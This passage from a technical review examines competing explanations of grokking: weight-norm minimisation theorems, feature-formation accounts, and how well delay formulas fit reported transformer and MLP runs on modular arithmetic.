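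A two-stage path does not require large starting weights. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, as λ tends to zero. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without decay and reach a solution that fits the data. Then, over times of order 1/λ, they drift along the set of fitted solutions in the direction that reduces the norm fastest, and end up near a KKT point of the problem of minimising the norm on that set.

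In Musat's example, the set of fitted solutions is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The fast stage moves the weights to (0, 2), the point on the line nearest to where they started, and the slow stage moves them along the line to (1, 1). In larger networks the set is usually curved and has many dimensions, but the two stages are the same.

Boursier and colleagues demonstrated this on a 20 × 20 table of numbers built from three simple patterns, with half of its entries hidden. The network soon fitted the visible entries, but used more patterns than it needed. Between times of about 100 and 10,000, with 1/λ at 1,000, all but three patterns faded, and those three matched the true ones. They stress that the theorem is only about optimisation and doesn't guarantee a lower test loss. For that, they rely on the observation that smaller norms often go with better generalisation.

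*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves exactly the case of a linear model trained with momentum and squared error. Moving the weights in some directions, such as the difference w₁ − w₂ above, changes the model's answers on unseen inputs but not on the training data. Kim calls these directions the grokking subspace. Moving the weights in other directions changes no answers at all, so drift along them can lower the norm without improving test performance. Weight decay is the only force acting along both kinds of direction, and for ordinary step sizes the weights settle more slowly along them than along any direction that affects the training answers.

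The type of decay matters in this model as well. If decay is added to the loss as a penalty, momentum accumulates it, and at the common momentum setting of 0.9 the slow directions shrink ten times as fast as when decay acts directly on the weights.

Kim lists several things the mechanism leaves unexplained, including the formation of new features, the abrupt jump in test accuracy and grokking without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. Gromov's modular-addition networks grokked with squared error and no regularisation. This may still be consistent with the theorem, because a network can get every training answer right well before its squared error reaches zero, and the theorem's slow stage starts only once the error is close to zero. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a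 model in which the delay can persist without weight decay, and regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test performance at all.

### Circles from norm minimisation alone

Musat independently proved much the same two-stage result, with a simple argument for why the network keeps fitting the data. Gradient flow never increases the sum of the training loss and the penalty λV, where V is the squared norm. If the network starts at zero loss with squared norm V₀, the sum starts at λV₀, so the training loss cannot exceed λV₀, which is close to zero when decay is weak. Musat also showed that near the fitted set the loss gradient points almost directly back towards it. The gradient therefore keeps the network on the set, while nothing opposes the part of the decay that acts along it.

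Musat then tested whether reducing the norm is enough to produce the Fourier solution. In a two-layer network, the first layer acts as the embedding table. Musat assumed that the second layer always takes the smallest-norm weights that fit the training pairs exactly, which leaves the sum of the two layers' squared norms to minimise. Musat updated the first layer using a closed-form expression for the gradient of this sum, instead of training the network in the usual way.

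The simulation used 70% of the 703 unordered pairs for p = 37. Training loss was exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. By the end, the embeddings lay on circles of equal size in separate planes, and each circle used a different group of hidden units.

This is the best evidence for the norm account among these results, because the updates were driven only by the pressure to fit the training pairs with small weights. It still can't separate the norm account from the feature-formation account, since test accuracy couldn't rise until the circles formed, and they formed because circles make the total norm smaller. The simulation also left out memorisation by starting the network on the fitted set, and it covered only five runs of a small network.

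### How far the theorems cover the usual experiments

None of the theorems applies directly to the transformer runs that made grokking famous.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Boursier and colleagues | Musat | Usual transformer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | exponential with two classes, or squared error | any smooth loss for which the weights stay bounded | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Network | smooth; scaling the weights scales the output | smooth, with a well-behaved fitted set | smooth, with at least as many weights as target values | ReLU units |
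| Starting weights | very large, with zero output | any that lead to a fitted solution | already fit the data | ordinary |
| Training | gradient flow, λ tending to zero | gradient flow, λ tending to zero | gradient flow, λ tending to zero | AdamW, often λ = 1 |

The choice of loss function matters most for the account in which the weights slide along a zero-loss set. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at a finite weight norm, so it has no such set. Boursier and colleagues name this as an open problem. Lyu and colleagues cover a close relative of cross-entropy, but only for very large starting weights.

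Musat's condition on the number of weights also fails. Training on 30% of the table for p = 113 gives about 3,830 pairs, each with 113 target values, or about 430,000 values in total, but the transformer has only a little over 220,000 weights. Musat's guarantee that the fitted set has no singular points holds for "almost every" set of target values, so an addition table, whose targets are very regular, could be an exception.

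AdamW causes a different difficulty because it scales each weight's gradient separately, which changes the direction of the step. A gradient that points straight back at the fitted set can therefore also move the network along it, so weight decay is no longer the only source of that movement. Kim leaves such optimisers for later work. The mechanism could still operate in real runs despite these mismatches. Lyu's ReLU network and a small ReLU network that Boursier and colleagues trained both behaved as the theory predicts, though neither meets its smoothness condition.

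### The Norm-Hierarchy Transition framework

In March 2026 Truong and Truong proposed that the same mechanism applies far beyond arithmetic. Their Norm-Hierarchy Transition framework covers any training problem whose fitted solutions include two separate regions. In the shortcut region the network relies on something that happens to work on the training data, and they count memorisation as a shortcut. In the structured region it uses what actually determines the answer, as the Fourier solution does. The framework has two main conditions:

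- **Norm ordering.** There are two numbers V_sc > V_st such that every shortcut solution has a squared norm of at least V_sc, and at least one structured solution has a squared norm of at most V_st.
- **Shortcut accessibility.** Training reaches a low loss while the squared norm is still at least V_sc, which they take to mean that it reaches the shortcut first.

The argument also assumes that the gradient vanishes on the fitted set and changes smoothly, and that the learning rate is at most λ divided by a constant that measures how fast the gradient changes. Truong and Truong conclude that the network moves from the shortcut to the structured solution after a delay that grows with the logarithm of V_sc/V_st and shrinks as weight decay gets stronger.

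Their proof covers less than that. It sets the gradient to zero, so each step multiplies all the weights by the same factor, apart from random noise, and it calculates how long the squared norm takes to fall from V_sc to V_st. In Musat's example, this would shrink (0, 2) towards zero. When the squared norm reached 2, the same as the structured solution's, the weights would be (0, 1.41), and the model would wrongly answer 1 + 1 with 1.41 and 3 + 5 with 7.07. The theorems of Boursier and colleagues and of Musat cover the movement along the fitted set that this proof leaves out, but under their own conditions.

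The norm ordering does support the weaker conclusion that a network can't be using a shortcut if it still fits the data once its squared norm is below V_sc, because no shortcut solution is that small. But this happens as soon as the squared norm crosses V_sc, and the proof doesn't establish where the network goes next. Truong and Truong also give a matching minimum delay for every first-order method with regularisation. Their proof assumes that the squared norm can't shrink faster than a fixed multiple of ηλ per step, which is most of what they need to prove.

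### Three regimes of weight decay

The framework divides training into three regimes by the strength of weight decay. With weak decay, the network finds the shortcut and stays there. With intermediate decay, it finds the shortcut and later leaves it, which is grokking. With strong decay, it never fits the training data. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law*, Truong and colleagues likewise limit their claim that the delay is proportional to 1/λ to an intermediate regime.

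This description agrees with other experiments. Lyu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the network generalise earlier, but above a fairly low limit, training accuracy collapsed.

Truong and Truong include the regimes in their main theorem, but the proof doesn't derive them. By their formula, the delay is finite for any decay above zero, so "weak" can only mean that the delay is longer than the training run. At a fixed learning rate, sufficiently weak decay also violates the theorem's condition on the learning rate. Strong decay is outside the theorem because the theorem assumes that the network reaches the shortcut, and a network that never fits the training data doesn't reach it.

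### Which solution has the larger norm?

Truong and Truong justify their norm ordering by arguing that a shortcut puts a lot of weight on a few predictive features, such as the colour of a picture's border, while a structured solution spreads its weight over many. This may hold for images, but it fits modular addition badly, because there the transformer's structured solution uses only a handful of frequencies while memorisation spreads over all of them. Varma and colleagues' argument about stored answers is a better reason for the ordering in this case.

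They cite the same definition but reverse this ordering when they explain why training reaches the shortcut first. They reason that training starts with a norm far below that of either solution, so it reaches the solution with the smaller norm first. But if the shortcut had the smaller norm, weight decay would favour it and would not move the network away from it. Their assumption about the starting norm also conflicts with the transformer run in *Omnigrok*, where the norm ended below its starting value.

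They offer two further reasons that don't involve the norm. Gradient descent tends to learn simple functions first, and shortcuts tend to occupy wide, flat regions of the loss. Neither obviously applies to an addition table, since thousands of stored answers are not simpler than addition. For modular arithmetic, "shortcut first" is best read as an observation the framework assumes.

Truong and Truong also extend the framework to emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. They conjecture that the difference between the two norms may shrink as models grow, so that above a certain size the transition finishes before training ends, but they report no experiments on this. Here they again describe the shortcut as having the smaller norm, which makes V_sc/V_st less than 1 and its logarithm negative, so the formula gives a negative delay. Going back to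 the original definition fixes the sign, but whether the difference shrinks in larger models would still have to be measured.

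## The rival account: the delay is the time features take to form

In Musat's simulation, the circles formed while the weight norm fell, so either change could explain the late rise in test accuracy. According to the feature-formation account, the circles cause the rise, and the delay is the time they take to form.

Stated this way, the account is hard to dispute but not very informative. A network can't add unseen numbers without features that suit addition, so the delay must last at least until those features form. To compete with the norm account, it also has to explain why they form slowly. Its supporters have proposed several causes, including weight decay.

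### Fitting the data with fixed features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) set out to explain grokking without weight decay in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. Their two-layer network, trained on addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent with no weight decay, grokked while its weight norm rose.

Their explanation starts from lazy training. While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the network's output is roughly

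f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives the fixed features of the input x. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of two inputs' gradients, and it measures how far a training step on one input moves the network's output for the other. The kernel stays constant in lazy training and changes in rich training.

Kumar and colleagues worked out the consequences for a toy problem in which the inputs are D random numbers and the target is the square of one weighted sum of them. Each hidden unit outputs h + (ε/2)h², so when ε is small the starting features are almost linear and poorly suited to representing a square. A network with fixed features then needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalise, whereas one that can learn the right weighted sum needs a number roughly proportional to D. With an intermediate amount of data, the network that can learn the sum first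 fits its examples using mostly linear functions, which raises the test loss. Its weights turn towards the right sum only later.

A delay therefore requires a lazy start, starting features that suit the task badly, and enough data to generalise with learned features but not with fixed ones. Kumar and colleagues varied the laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. A large α makes training lazy, as large starting weights do. In both the toy problem and addition modulo 23, a large α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the delay vanished at α = 0.15.

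One experiment varied the match between features and task by building target labels from patterns in the network's starting kernel. The network generalised at once when the labels came from the strongest pattern, grokked when they came from the 70th strongest, and never generalised when they came from the 100th.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the large starting weights in *Omnigrok* delayed generalisation because they made training lazy. In their own two-layer network, doubling the starting weights had about the same effect as multiplying the output by four.

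### Why fixed features fail on modular addition

In a related result for addition modulo p, *Why Do You Grok?* proves that a kernel fixed before training can't generalise unless it sees at least some constant fraction of all possible examples. The proof uses the fact that the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so a table with shuffled symbols is exactly as hard to learn as the original by gradient descent from random weights. A fixed kernel has to fit all the shuffled tables equally well, and there are far too many of them for one set of features. In one version of the task, the network has to determine whether c is the right answer to a + b, using squared error. Below the required fraction, the kernel's average error on this task is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero.

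A fixed kernel can still fit the training data if the network is wide enough. Networks that fit the data with small weights, on the other hand, need only about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs to generalise, ignoring constants and logarithms. That share shrinks as p grows, and experiments with p up to 613 agreed with this rate. ("Small" refers here mainly to the largest single weight. The paper chose this measure because of a theorem that full-batch AdamW, if it converges, ends at a solution with a limit on the largest weight.)

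The theorem doesn't specify the size of the constant fraction. Grokking experiments usually train on 30 to 50% of the table, which is itself a constant fraction, so the theorem alone doesn't show that fixed features fail there. The measurements in the same paper are more direct evidence. In a network with one hidden layer, the tangent kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights removed the delay.

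### Features that improve before test accuracy does

In the strict form of the lazy-to-rich account, feature learning begins only when test accuracy starts to rise. Chou and colleagues tested this by treating the network as an encoder and a readout. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, and the readout, which is the final layer, turns that list into scores.

They judged the encoder mainly by its *critical dimension*. To find it, they randomly projected the encoder's outputs into fewer and fewer dimensions and noted the smallest number at which a linear classifier could still separate the answers at least half the time. A low critical dimension means the features separate the answers robustly.

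Chou and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations and a parity task. In every combination of task and architecture, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy began to rise, so the features were improving while the test curve was flat. This early fall made up roughly 20 to 80% of the total on training examples and 5 to 50% on unseen ones. The strict account is still nearly right in some settings, where only about 5% of the fall on unseen examples came before accuracy started to rise.

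Chou and colleagues also looked at why the readout doesn't use the improving features sooner. They measured how well the features line up with the correct answers, separately for training and unseen examples, which shows which set of examples the readout's next updates will favour. The gap between the two alignments was usually largest after the network had fitted its training data but before test accuracy began to rise. It then closed as the network generalised. In versions of the tasks without grokking, the gap was much smaller. They take this as evidence that the readout adapts faster than the encoder.

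This is the most careful description of the plateau in terms of features. It comes from observing runs without changing the encoder's speed, so it establishes the order of events but not what determines how fast they happen.

### A flaw in the transformer experiment

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found a problem with using the output scale α to measure laziness. When Kumar and colleagues changed α, they also divided the learning rate by α² to keep the early learning speed the same. This is correct for plain gradient descent with squared error. But AdamW already cancels the size of the gradient, so dividing by α² instead changes the step size and the weight decay per step, ηλ. At α = 0.15 the rule multiplies both by 44, and either change alone would shorten the delay.

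Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer with the learning rate held fixed, and the trend reversed. Networks with a larger α generalised sooner. The transformer result no longer supports the idea that laziness causes the delay. The toy problem and the network for addition modulo 23 used plain gradient descent with squared error, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

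Singh and colleagues also argue that their transformers were never really lazy, because the number of dimensions that the features effectively occupied on the training pairs changed throughout training. A feature can change without becoming more useful, so the critical dimension is better evidence that useful features develop early.

They then altered the speed of grokking by inserting layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and variance, at different points in the transformer. Normalising the input to the MLP shortened the delay most. Normalising only the vectors that determine the attention weights kept the network from generalising within 10,000 epochs.

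In the transformer without normalisation, removing the length of the MLP's input and keeping only its direction raised the training loss considerably, most of all while the network was memorising. This suggests that the MLP's input matters because the network was using its length as a shortcut. Across the four main variants, the networks generalised in the same order as Fourier structure appeared in their embedding tables.

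### How weight decay could cause feature learning

It remains unclear why features keep developing after a network has fitted its data, when the loss does little to change the weights. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) propose that weight decay drives this development. Their theory covers squared error, with weight decay added to the loss as a penalty. The penalty keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets, so some error remains however long the network trains.

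How much of a pattern in the answers stays unlearned depends on the features. Let s be the strength of the tangent kernel along that pattern, and let μ be the weight decay divided by the constant that multiplies the squared error in the loss. With one hidden layer and a fixed kernel, the unlearned fraction is 2μ/(s + 2μ), which is 1% when s = 198μ and 10% when s = 18μ. Relative to the size of each pattern, the errors are largest where the current features represent the pattern worst, and these errors change the features.

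For addition the natural patterns are the Fourier waves. Take one of them, and let y be its size in the target and r the remaining error, meaning output minus target. In suitably scaled time, r and s change together:

dr/dt ≈ −(s + 2μ) r − 2μy

ds/dt ≈ −a r − 2μs

The coefficient a measures how strongly the error changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues assume that it is positive and roughly constant. The error is negative when the output falls short of the target, so the term −ar makes the kernel stronger. The error settles quickly to about −2μy/(s + 2μ), and substituting this value gives the slow growth of the features:

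ds/dt ≈ 2μ (ay/(s + 2μ) − s).

The leading factor 2μ means that weight decay sets the speed. The delay in training steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), as in the norm account. Without decay, growth stops once the error reaches zero. If decay is too strong, s levels off at −μ + √(μ² + ay), which may be too low for the network to get unseen pairs right. Accuracy can jump while s grows smoothly, because many unseen pairs may switch to the right answer at about the same value of s.

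The theory could connect the two accounts, since in it weight decay causes the delay and features take time to form. But its mechanism differs from the norm account's, because its equations contain no threshold for the norm. Weight decay helps features form by leaving an error, although it also hinders them by shrinking the weights directly, through the term −2μs.

### The sweep over learning rate and weight decay

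For a run of T steps, the theory gives the lowest learning rate at which the network still has time to generalise:

η = 1/(2λT) × ∫ (s + 2μ)/(ay − s² − 2μs) ds.

The integral runs from the kernel's strength just after fitting to the strength at which the network generalises. When decay is weak, the integral hardly changes, so the boundary between memorising and grokking should follow η ∝ 1/λ.

Pracher and colleagues tested this on 1,890 one-block transformers, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays. The task was addition modulo 23, with 368 training pairs and 161 unseen ones. They trained each network with full-batch SGD for 60,000 steps, using squared error on the output probabilities as the loss. Networks with weak decay memorised the training pairs, those in a middle band grokked, and those with strong decay or a very high learning rate failed.

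Between λ = 0.00001 and λ = 0.0003, the boundary between memorising and grokking followed η ≈ 0.000017/λ. Multiplying ηλ at this boundary by the run length T gives ηλT ≈ 1. Among the networks that grokked, the median value of ηλ times the number of steps to 80% test accuracy was 0.92. Over that many steps, decay alone would shrink the weights to about 40% of their initial size. The sweep also shows that a transformer can grok under SGD with decay thousands of times weaker than the λ = 1 at which SGD failed in the delay-law experiments.

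A companion sweep of 7,560 MLPs produced a similar map, but the boundary was steeper than the theory predicts, with η falling roughly as λ^−1.17 at weak decay. Each sweep used one random seed and one split of the table for all its networks, so neither measures how much the boundary varies between runs.

The agreement is also weaker evidence for this particular mechanism than it appears. Pracher and colleagues fitted the constants in the MLP curve to the boundary rather than measuring them from the kernels. In the best fit, the kernel's strength grows by only 0.03% between memorising and generalising, and the formula needs an extra factor of 25 to get the time right. They therefore treat these as effective values that don't measure the actual amount of feature learning. The timing also can't distinguish between the accounts because, as they point out, models whose features never change, such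 as Kim's linear model, produce the same 1/(ηλ) timing.

Their other experiments examine features more directly. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel kept getting clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was flat for much of that time. They also trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same starting weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra loss that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained network. After that, both trained on the same loss. The networks given the extra loss reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

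This is good evidence that forming the features earlier makes the model generalise earlier. The norm account does not obviously predict this result, unless the extra loss also changed the norm in a way that speeds up generalisation.

### Supplying the structure from outside

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tried to control which features form. The network was the usual one-layer transformer, trained using AdamW on 30% of the table for p = 97. Howe added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of training pairs in the same group and pushes other pairs apart. What varied was the grouping:

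- In the true grouping, pairs with the same a + b belonged together.
- In the related but wrong grouping, pairs with the same a − b did. This requires the same waves in a and b but combines them differently.
- In the random grouping, the groups had the same sizes as the true ones but followed no rule.

The contrastive loss also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe therefore trained a control network for each true-grouping run, without the contrastive loss but with its weight norm set to match that run's at every step.

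| Training | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs | Median epochs to generalise | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
| True grouping | 22 of 30 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on the strength of the loss | 2,000 |
| Wrong grouping (a − b) | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random grouping | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Ordinary, with the raised norm | 0 of 15 | – | – |

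Howe concludes that the time needed to form the right structure causes the delay. The best case supports this, since the true grouping cut one seed's time from 5,500 epochs to 2,000, but the typical case does not. The median run took 0.8 times as long as ordinary training with the same seed at the strongest setting, and about 1.2 times as long at the two weaker settings. Eight of the 30 runs failed to generalise in time, while all ten ordinary runs succeeded.

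The random grouping shows that the wrong features can block generalisation, but not what causes the ordinary delay. It trained the network to treat unrelated pairs as alike, and at the strongest setting it also delayed memorisation to between 10,000 and 15,000 epochs. The a − b grouping is more informative. If the delay were mainly the time needed to form waves in the embedding table, a loss that requires those same waves should have shortened it, but the median run was slower than ordinary training. Howe takes this to mean that only the exact structure of the task shortens the delay. The higher norm could also have offset any time saved.

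The control with the raised norm partly supports both accounts. Ordinary training at that norm did not generalise in the time allowed. The scores grew to around 10,000, the network became almost certain of its answers, and no Fourier structure formed. This happened even when Howe copied the norm from a run that had generalised in half the usual time. A high norm can therefore stop features from forming, as the norm account predicts. But networks with the true or the a − b grouping did generalise at similar norms, so the norm alone doesn't determine the outcome. Howe infers that the delay law of Truong and colleagues applies only to training that gives the network no help with the structure.

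Howe's largest speed-up came from combining the true grouping with a norm held at 45. All ten runs generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. In a follow-up, Howe used groups based on bands of magnitude, which are orderly but can't be expressed with waves. Only 1 of 15 runs generalised, so an orderly grouping isn't enough if it requires features that the Fourier solution doesn't use.

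### Spectral entropy and the norm-matched control

Some of the researchers behind the delay formula have also produced evidence for the feature account. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tracks how widely the features of a one-layer transformer spread over the available dimensions. It measures this spread by spectral entropy, which is 1 when the features vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. The transformers trained on 20% of the table for p = 97 and took 14,360 steps on average to generalise, while their spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61.

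The abstract describes 0.609 as a threshold that every run crossed about 1,020 steps before generalising, which doesn't fit the paper's own definitions. 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation. Single runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some generalised before their entropy had fallen to 0.609. The 1,020 steps are counted from an earlier event, a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 over five successive measurements, which came before generalisation in all ten runs.

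To test whether entropy has a causal effect, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's features into each example's features during training, which keeps the features spread out. Generalisation came 5,020 steps later on average. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs, the delay grew by 8,304 steps in the 28 of 30 runs that generalised. They conclude that entropy, not the norm, is the primary driver.

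The experiment shows that two sets of networks can follow the same norm over time and generalise at very different steps. It is weaker evidence about entropy, because mixing in another example's features also makes the training task harder. The paper's MLPs also weaken the case for entropy, since their entropy fell in the same way but they never generalised. A fall in entropy shows only that the features have become concentrated, and they can concentrate on the wrong things.

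In five further runs, Truong and colleagues measured what the transformers' features concentrated on by scoring how closely their main directions of variation matched Fourier waves, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. The score rose from 0.115 at the start to about 0.25 by step 200, then to about 0.62 over the thousands of steps before generalisation. In the MLPs it ended near 0.05. The rise in the transformers agrees with the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, which also show the Fourier solution growing throughout the plateau.

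### Fourier energy before generalisation

Truong and colleagues made a similar measurement in their delay-law experiments. They took the 21 frequencies that carried 99% of the energy in their finished networks' outputs and tracked the share of energy outside them, the *non-Fourier energy*. Across five runs with p = 97, this share averaged 0.119 before grokking and 0.0025 afterwards, and it stayed low for the remaining 5,000 steps of training. A network that answered unseen pairs at random would have a share of about 0.78 or more.

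Almost 90% of the energy was already in the final frequencies while the network was still failing on unseen pairs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to transformers' built-in bias towards Fourier features, but it could equally mean that much of the Fourier solution had already formed. They measured only every 500 steps, and these networks generalised between steps 1,600 and 2,000, so there were few measurements between memorisation and generalisation.

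Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the norm account, in which the network stays at a memorising solution until its norm is low enough and then moves to a Fourier one. The two solutions seem to coexist for much of the delay. The last 12% of the energy still matters a lot, because the loss on unseen pairs fell along with it.

### Whether weight decay drives, permits or accompanies feature formation

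In both accounts, the first fit doesn't generalise, the Fourier solution grows while test accuracy is flat, and stronger weight decay usually shortens the delay. They differ on how weight decay and the falling norm relate to the growth of features.

Weight decay may drive the formation of features. Pracher and colleagues theorise that it creates the error that makes them grow. Nanda and colleagues' run without weight decay fits this view, since the Fourier solution never began to form. But the norm need not fall for this to happen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a stage, after the network has fitted its training data, in which weight decay already removes unneeded frequencies while the norm is still growing. Decay dominates and the norm falls only in a later, slower stage.

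Alternatively, weight decay may let features form by shrinking weights that are too large, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues suggest something similar when discussing the limits of their own account. Howe's control is also consistent with this, because the raised norm was enough to keep features from forming in ordinary training.

The falling weight norm may also accompany the formation of Fourier features without causing it. If the Fourier solution has a lower norm than the memorising one, the norm would drop as the network switches to it, whatever caused the switch. Networks that grok without weight decay suggest this, as do the spectral-entropy runs, in which the norm rose and then levelled off.

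An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by holding the network's norm constant after memorisation. If the fall in norm drives feature formation, the network should never generalise. If a low norm permits feature formation, the network should generalise sooner at lower norms. If the fall only accompanies feature formation, the choice of norm should make little difference to the delay.

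## Do measured delays follow the formula?

The norm account gives a formula for the delay if the squared norm V shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step after memorisation. Call that fraction γ, the contraction rate. The time V takes to fall from V_mem, its value at memorisation, to V_post, the value at which it later settles, is then

T_grok − T_mem ≈ (1/γ) × log(V_mem/V_post).

Weight decay shrinks the weights, so γ should be proportional to ηλ and the delay to 1/(ηλ). At fixed η and λ, the delay should grow with the logarithm of the norm ratio V_mem/V_post. The first prediction has matched experiments much better than the second.

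Most of the papers on this delay law come from one group. In March 2026, Truong and colleagues reported 258 runs on modular addition, using half of the table for training and batches of 512 pairs. In May, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether constants measured at one setting predict the delay at others. The May runs used 40% of the table for training and processed every training pair at each step. Both papers mainly used one-layer transformers trained with AdamW.

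### How fast the norm falls

In the first March experiment, Truong and colleagues ran one setting (p = 97, η = 0.001, λ = 1) with ten random seeds. They fitted the curve V = Aρ^t + C to the squared norm V after memorisation, where C is the floor that V approaches. The fit had an R² of around 0.999, and the distance to the floor shrank by 0.14% per step, or about 1.4ηλ.

They compare the measured contraction rate of the squared norm with ηλ and conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction by about 40%. But weight decay shrinks the weights at rate ηλ, so it shrinks the squared norm at about 2ηλ. The measured rate is slower than that, presumably because the gradient steps add some weight back.

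The May runs gave a much lower rate, with a median of 0.48ηλ over 39 runs. Much of the difference comes from the floor. Truong and colleagues estimated this rate by fitting a straight line to log V, which assumes that V keeps falling towards zero. As V nears the floor, log V flattens and the fitted line becomes shallower.

Suppose V starts at 3,900 and approaches a floor of 300 at a rate of 1.4ηλ. Over the first 1,000 steps, log V falls at an average rate of 1.2ηλ. Over 3,000 steps the average is 0.8ηλ, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. The May delays were about three times as long as the March ones, so the May fits included more of the flat part of the curve. Adding a floor to the fit raised the rate from 0.6ηλ to 1.1ηλ for the one-layer transformer at p = 97, and from 0.4ηλ to 1.7ηλ for an MLP. The remaining difference from the March value may come from the different data and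 batches.

The formula's apparent accuracy also depends on the choice of rate. In the ten March runs, the predicted delays average 1,251 steps, 25% more than the measured average of 1,000. Truong and colleagues say these predictions use the fitted rate, but they match a rate of 2ηλ, which assumes that weight decay acts alone. V fell from an average of 3,716 to about 300, and for that drop the formula gives about 1,800 steps at the fitted rate, roughly 80% more than measured.

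### Changing the weight decay

Truong and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 5, with ten runs at each value. They list the grokking time instead of the delay, but they also give a norm-adjusted time, which is the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the log norm ratio. The delays in the table below are calculated from those numbers.

| λ | Regime | Runs that generalised | T_grok | V_mem | V_post | log(V_mem/V_post) | Implied delay | Formula, γ = 2ηλ |
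|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | weak | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | weak | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | intermediate | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 1.94 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | intermediate | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 2.37 | 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | intermediate | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 2.40 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
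| 1 | intermediate | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 2.28 | 990 | 1,140 |
| 2 | strong | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | about 0 | – | about 0 |
| 5 | strong | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – | – | – |

In the intermediate regime, the formula comes within about 20% of every measured delay, which is good for a formula with no fitted constant. But most of this accuracy comes from the factor 1/λ. As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the delay grows about 12-fold. The formula predicts 8.5-fold growth, while simple inverse proportionality predicts 10-fold, which is closer. The delay multiplied by λ varies by about 11% across the four settings, and dividing this product by the log norm ratio increases the variation to 17%.

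Truong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they start from T_grok, which grows only sixfold. They say it falls short of tenfold because stronger decay shrinks the log norm ratio, but that ratio rises from 1.94 to 2.28 in their table. A better explanation is that T_grok includes the time to memorise, which was about 600 steps at λ = 0.1 and 1,100 at λ = 1.

The failures at weak decay are little evidence against the formula, because those runs ended after 15,000 steps. If the delay is inversely proportional to λ, a run at λ = 0.01 would have needed more than 100,000. The results at λ = 2 are harder to reconcile with the formula. V_mem and V_post were almost equal in those runs, so the delay should have been close to zero, but the three that generalised took more than 40,000 steps on average. In the May experiments, three runs at the same η, λ and p generalised after a median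 of 1,400 steps, so the upper limit on useful weight decay depends on other details of training.

The best independent evidence comes from Schiffman (2026). *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* varied λ from 0.3 to 3 at p = 53, with 12 runs at each value, and checked accuracy at every step. The delay was proportional to λ^−1.02 in one-layer transformers and λ^−0.95 in two-layer ones. Both exponents are close to the predicted −1.

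The formula does not cover runs that never memorise, such as the March runs with SGD at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Truong and colleagues repeated that failure in May with three SGD runs of 20,000 steps, none of which exceeded 1.9% training accuracy. The March paper infers that grokking requires an optimiser like AdamW, but the SGD runs of Pracher and colleagues contradict this.

### Changing the learning rate

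If the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate, T_grok × η should stay roughly constant. In the March runs, the product rose from 1.68 to 10.04 as η fell, while in the May runs it barely changed. All the runs below used p = 97 and λ = 1. The March times are means, and the May times are medians except for the approximate value at η = 0.001.

| η | March: T_grok | March: T_grok × η | May: T_grok | May: T_grok × η |
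|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.68 | 1,700 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.76 | about 3,000 | 3.0 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.64 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.14 | – | – |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.04 | 35,600 | 3.6 |

Truong and colleagues nevertheless report an R² of 0.92 for a straight line fitted to the March times against 1/η. The slowest runs dominate this fit. At η = 0.001 the line gives a grokking time of about −70 steps, and at η = 0.002 about −5,400.

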